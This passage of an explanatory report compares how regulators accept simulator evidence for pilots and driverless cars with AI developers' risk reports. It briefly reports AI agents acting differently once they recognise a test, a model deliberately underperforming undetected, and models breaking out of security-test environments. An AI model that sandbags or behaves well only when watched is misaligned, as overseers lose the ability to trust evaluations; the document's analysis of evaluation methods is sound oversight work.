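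The effect of recognising a test also depends on whether the test measures ability or choice. An AI anaesthesia system that fails to recognise simulated anaphylaxis probably can't recognise the real thing either, even if it knows it is in a simulation. An exception would be a system that deliberately underperforms, which Astra could do undetected when researchers told it to. An agent, however, might decline to falsify records only because it has recognised the test. Testers can check for this by running the same scenario with and without a line that calls it a test. If the results differ, those with the line are poor evidence of how the agent will behave at work, and those without it may still be too favourable.

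## How regulators accept results from simulators

Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators because rehearsing them in a real airliner would put the crew at risk. Aviation regulators accept results from this training only if the simulator has passed a long series of tests. Driverless cars are coming under similar rules, but general AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have no equivalent yet.

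### How a flight simulator earns its grade

For many years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let airlines use simulators to add to training in the aircraft but not to replace it completely. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), this changed in 1980, and airlines have since been able to do up to 100 per cent of the required training, testing and checking in simulators, depending on the simulator's grade.

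To earn a grade, a simulator has to reproduce real flights:

1. Test pilots fly the aircraft through a set of manoeuvres while instruments record how they move the controls and how the aircraft responds.
2. Engineers feed the same control movements into the simulator.
3. They compare the two responses. The FAA publishes a list of these tests, with a permitted difference for each. In a normal take-off, the simulator's speed must stay within 3 knots of the real aircraft's, its nose angle within 1.5 degrees and its height within 20 feet.
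4. Pilots who know the aircraft fly the simulator and judge whether it behaves as it should.

The FAA can accept predictions and engineers' simulations in place of some flight recordings. This is useful for conditions too dangerous to fly in, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing one model with another.

Full flight simulators, the most realistic machines, have grades from A to D, and simpler training devices have grades from 4 to 7, according to the FAA's *Aviation Training Device Credit for Pilot Certification*. A table in the rules lists which tasks each grade is good enough for. An experienced airline pilot can learn to fly a new type of aircraft entirely in a grade D simulator. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may then have passengers on board, with an instructor supervising.

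A simulator can lose its grade. Its operator has to repeat the flight-data tests during the year and, within the 24 hours before each use, check that everything works. FAA inspectors also return regularly. If a modification changes how the aircraft handles, the simulator has to be updated to match.

Under the standard US rules, an airline captain also needs a proficiency check every 12 months, and another check or a simulator course every six months. Many large airlines follow an alternative programme with its own FAA-approved schedule. A six-month interval is cautious compared with medical practice. Canada's compulsory anaesthesia scenarios are a one-off requirement for certification, although Ansquer and colleagues found no remaining benefit four years after a course. Medicine also has no official scheme for grading mannequins against recordings of real patients.

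### The simulator exercise behind Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 took off from New York and flew into the turbulent air behind a Boeing 747. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other several times within a few seconds. (The rudder, the movable part of the tail fin, swings the nose left or right.) The resulting force tore the fin off. All 260 people on the aircraft and five people on the ground died.

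The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the rudder movements were unnecessary and excessive. It found that the Airbus A300's very sensitive rudder controls had contributed to them, as had an American Airlines course that taught pilots to recover from unusual positions and included a misleading simulator exercise.

In the exercise, the instructor told the pilots that they were following a large aircraft. The simulator then rolled steeply to one side and temporarily reduced the effect of the pilot's controls, so that the roll would become severe enough to practise on. Pilots could conclude that turbulence behind another aircraft is far more violent than it usually is, and that overcoming it takes large control movements. In the real A300, at that speed, about three centimetres of pedal movement turned the rudder as far as it would go. A simulator's tail fin can't break off, so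 pilots couldn't learn there that such large control movements were dangerous.

Investigators can't be sure what a dead pilot learned from a course, but in this case they had unusually direct evidence. A captain who had flown with the first officer years earlier remembered him using the rudder aggressively in another aircraft's wake and citing the course as his reason.

The exercise was what trainers call negative training, practice that makes people worse at the real task. The simulator may well have matched the A300 closely in ordinary flight. The flaw came from the people who wrote the scenario. The writer of a malignant hyperthermia case could make the same kind of mistake by teaching residents that turning up the ventilator does nothing.

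### The stall accidents of 2009

An aircraft *stalls* when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, which feels wrong when the aircraft is already falling.

Colgan Air Flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009 when a vibrating control column warned the captain that a stall was near. He pulled back, which raised the nose and caused the stall. A safety device then pushed the column forward to lower the nose, and he pulled against it. The crash killed all 49 people on the aircraft and one on the ground.

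Less than four months later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled at about 38,000 feet. The crew never recognised the stall, although the warning sounded for much of the descent, and all 228 people on board died.

The two crews had practised *approaches* to a stall in simulators, where the pilot recovers at the first warning. Colgan's pilots had not practised with the device that pushes the column forward, and the Air France pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude. Airlines had a good reason to stop at the warning, because engineers had seldom tested their simulators beyond it. If a pilot kept pulling back, the simulator's response was largely guesswork. A real aircraft may shake violently or drop a wing, while the simulated one might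 stay level and recover easily. Practising full stalls in the simulator could therefore have given pilots false confidence.

Regulators had to change the training and the simulators together. The FAA's *Air Carrier Training* lists a November 2013 rule that requires training in stalls and upsets, and a March 2016 rule on the simulators needed for that training. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, ten years after the Colgan crash.

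The 2016 rule, the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016), sets new standards for full stalls and for recovery from upsets. Several of its requirements address the faults behind the three accidents:

- A simulator used for full-stall training has to represent the aircraft's behaviour to at least 10 degrees beyond the angle at which it stalls.
- The company supplying the stall model has to declare where it is known to be unreliable.
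- A pilot with experience of stalling the aircraft, or a similar one, has to judge whether the simulated stall is realistic.
- The instructor needs a display that shows when the simulator has left the range in which it is known to be accurate.
- The simulator generally may not weaken the pilot's controls to create an upset, as American's exercise had done.

An older simulator that could not meet the stall standards could stay in use for other tasks. A pilot's performance in it can therefore be good evidence that the pilot can handle an engine failure, but no evidence about a full stall. Simulator results are evidence only for tasks on which someone has validated the simulator, and its realism in those tasks can make it harder to notice that others have not been validated.

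Like malignant hyperthermia, the emergency is too rare for a trial to show whether the new training saves lives. But flight simulators at least have to match recordings of the real aircraft.

### Driverless cars under UN and European rules

The simulator in a pilot's check stands in for an aircraft, whose behaviour engineers can measure, while one used to test a driverless car must stand in for the road and everyone on it. Engineers can measure how quickly a car brakes on wet asphalt, but they cannot set a tolerance for how a frightened cyclist will behave.

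The UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It binds all of them except those that object or opt out, under the procedure in a treaty notice from the UN (2026). The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, takes effect only in countries that write it into their own law. Regulation 185 applies from January 2027, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software.

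The rules combine several kinds of evidence, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes:

- Auditors examine the manufacturer's *safety management system*, which is how the company finds hazards, decides what to do about them and controls changes.
- The manufacturer tests the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and has to show that each method is credible.
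- The manufacturer sets out its claims, arguments and evidence in a *safety case*, which has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
- After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor it and report serious occurrences.
- The car has to record data that investigators can use afterwards.

If the hazard is a child running out from behind a parked van, a simulator can run thousands of versions with different speeds, distances and light. A track test can repeat a few of them with a real car and a dummy, which would show whether the simulated brakes and sensors perform better than the real ones. Driving on public roads may turn up a situation that nobody thought to simulate, such as a child chasing a dog. None of these methods is likely to produce every rare event, so reports from cars in service are still needed to find others.

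The rules contain few fixed tests. They depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to a Japanese official cited by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. This makes it harder for a company to tune its car to a known test, as AI developers can do with a known scenario. But it leaves more to assessors' judgement, and two countries could read the same safety case differently. By November 2026, the UN forum was considering a guidance document meant to make these decisions more consistent (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

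The European Union already had its own rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which it has since amended, most recently in March 2026. The 2022 text covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in certain car parks. It requires manufacturers to choose three kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
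| Nominal | Ordinary situations that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee | A pedestrian waits at a crossing |
| Critical | Unexpected conditions, including those with an exceptionally low probability | Low sun blinds the cameras as a pedestrian steps out |
| Failure | A fault in the system or the vehicle | A sensor stops working at the crossing |

European law therefore explicitly requires manufacturers to consider tail events, though it is still the manufacturer who has to think of them.

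The Commission defines an unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle doing a comparable job. Under this standard alone, a car that drove into every closed lane would pass if it were much safer than human drivers everywhere else. The separate requirement for critical scenarios partly prevents this.

### How an authority judges a simulation

The European rules use the word *toolchain* for the set of programs that together make up a simulation, such as the models of the car, its sensors and the traffic. To decide whether a toolchain is credible, an assessor considers five properties:

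- *Capability*, or what the toolchain can represent, and the risks of relying on it
- *Accuracy*, or how closely its results match measurements
- *Correctness*, or whether the data and the programming are sound
- *Usability*, or whether the people running it have the training they need
- *Fitness for purpose*, or whether it suits the question and the conditions in which the car will operate

Engineers can check a simulator's accuracy by running the same test on a track and in simulation. Suppose they compare 40 emergency stops on dry roads at up to 60 km/h, and the simulated stopping point is always within half a metre of the real one. If the simulated car then stops two metres short of a child, the result is convincing. If it stops 30 centimetres short, the real car might hit the child, so the manufacturer should not count the run as a success. On a wet road, even the two-metre margin would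 be little evidence, because all 40 comparisons were made on dry roads.

The final UN negotiations addressed this problem. An amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The FAA requires a similar declaration for simulated stalls.

A manufacturer also has to show that it has tested enough kinds of situation, which Foretellix calls coverage. This is separate from showing that the simulator is accurate, because a toolchain can reproduce braking perfectly and still contain no construction closures. Even a thousand closures are of little use if the simulated cones are always upright and evenly spaced.

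Simulating other people is likely to remain the weakest part. A track test can check how the car brakes, but not whether the simulated pedestrians hesitate as often as real ones. Comparing simulated traffic with recordings helps, but mainly for ordinary situations.

Nobody knows yet how well the UN rules will work, because no car has been on the road under them. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but cautioned that they are the start of an evolving framework and do not definitively validate the technology.

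### Risk reports for general AI models

No regulator approves a general AI model in this way. Instead, some developers publish *risk reports* arguing that their own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 covers the models it had on 15 July. One section concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's claims there include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary.

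METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

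The doubt about detection is the most serious of these criticisms, because a method that often misses dangers provides little reassurance when it finds none. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a good method clears 95 per cent of safe models and 5 per cent of dangerous ones. If the method clears this model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6 per cent. If the method cleared 60 per cent of dangerous models instead, the chance would fall only to about 7 per cent.

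A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities also goes out of date as models improve. METR had assessed a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, seven weeks before its review of the July models appeared. METR (2026) based that assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

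METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In a March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that AI automating research posed very little risk.

That risk also shows how hard it is to apply a threshold. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on assumptions about task difficulty. That range is too wide to determine whether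 the true figure is above or below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Who controls the evidence

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review but did neither. METR has since gained much better access. According to a Japanese news article by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in October Anthropic began letting six METR staff use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team does, and gave up any veto over their published risk analysis.

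The company can still withhold evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

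Protecting commercial secrets is a reasonable concern, and aircraft manufacturers do not give away their flight-test recordings either. But the FAA can refuse to qualify a simulator if the agency does not get the data it needs, and anyone can read the tolerances a simulator must meet. METR has no such power, as Anthropic could decline its individual requests, and readers have no published tolerances to compare the results with.

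Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the science is not ready for formal verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce more evidence and publish as much as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. Flight simulation had the advantage that engineers already knew how to measure an aircraft's speed and height when the FAA began setting tolerances.

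### What an approval specifies

In the regulated fields, an approval that relies on simulation has six main elements. The last column shows the nearest equivalent for a general AI model.

| Element | Flight simulators and pilots | Driverless cars | General AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Manoeuvres allowed for the simulator's grade | The driving function and its use | No fixed list of tasks |
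| Conditions | One type of aircraft, with specified equipment | Roads, weather, times of day and other operating limits | Usage policies, which differ between products |
| Validated range | Flight conditions that engineers have checked | The documented scope and limits of each toolchain | No agreed method |
| Version | A simulator that matches the current aircraft | An identification number for the approved software | A model name and the date a report covers |
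| Expiry | Repeated tests of simulators and pilots | Review after relevant software changes | None, though a newer report may replace an old one |
| Monitoring | Regular inspections and incident reports | Required reports from cars in service | Company monitoring and some required incident reports |

Version numbers and monitoring are the closest to having an equivalent for AI systems. Developers name their models, and laws in California and the European Union require them to report some serious incidents. But a model's name does not fully identify what people are using, because a developer can change the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. A version number for the whole system would be more useful, like the European one for the software relevant to a car's approval.

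The largest gap is the lack of an agreed validated range. OpenAI's comparisons of simulated and real conversations are a start, but no body has decided how close the two must be or for which tasks the comparison holds. No one routinely inspects the test environments either. The four break-ins that Anthropic investigated all happened in security tests from a single supplier. Anthropic missed one from January 2026 in its first search and found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A check before every use, like the one for a flight simulator, might have caught the mistaken internet connection before any model used it.

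AI testing also lacks the expiry rule that applies to pilots. A pilot's check lapses after a set number of months whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the pilot then has to stop flying passengers until he or she passes another. An AI developer can keep a model in service after its risk report has gone out of date, and can usually decide for itself how to respond to a bad result. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's revised safety policy had dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

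A regulator can set almost all of these terms for an AI system with a narrow job. Utah's contract for AI acne prescriptions, for example, has a defined task, a list of permitted treatments, stages of review and a twelve-month limit. Nobody could write such terms for everything a general model might do, but a regulator could approve its uses one at a time, as the FAA approves the manoeuvres a simulator may teach.
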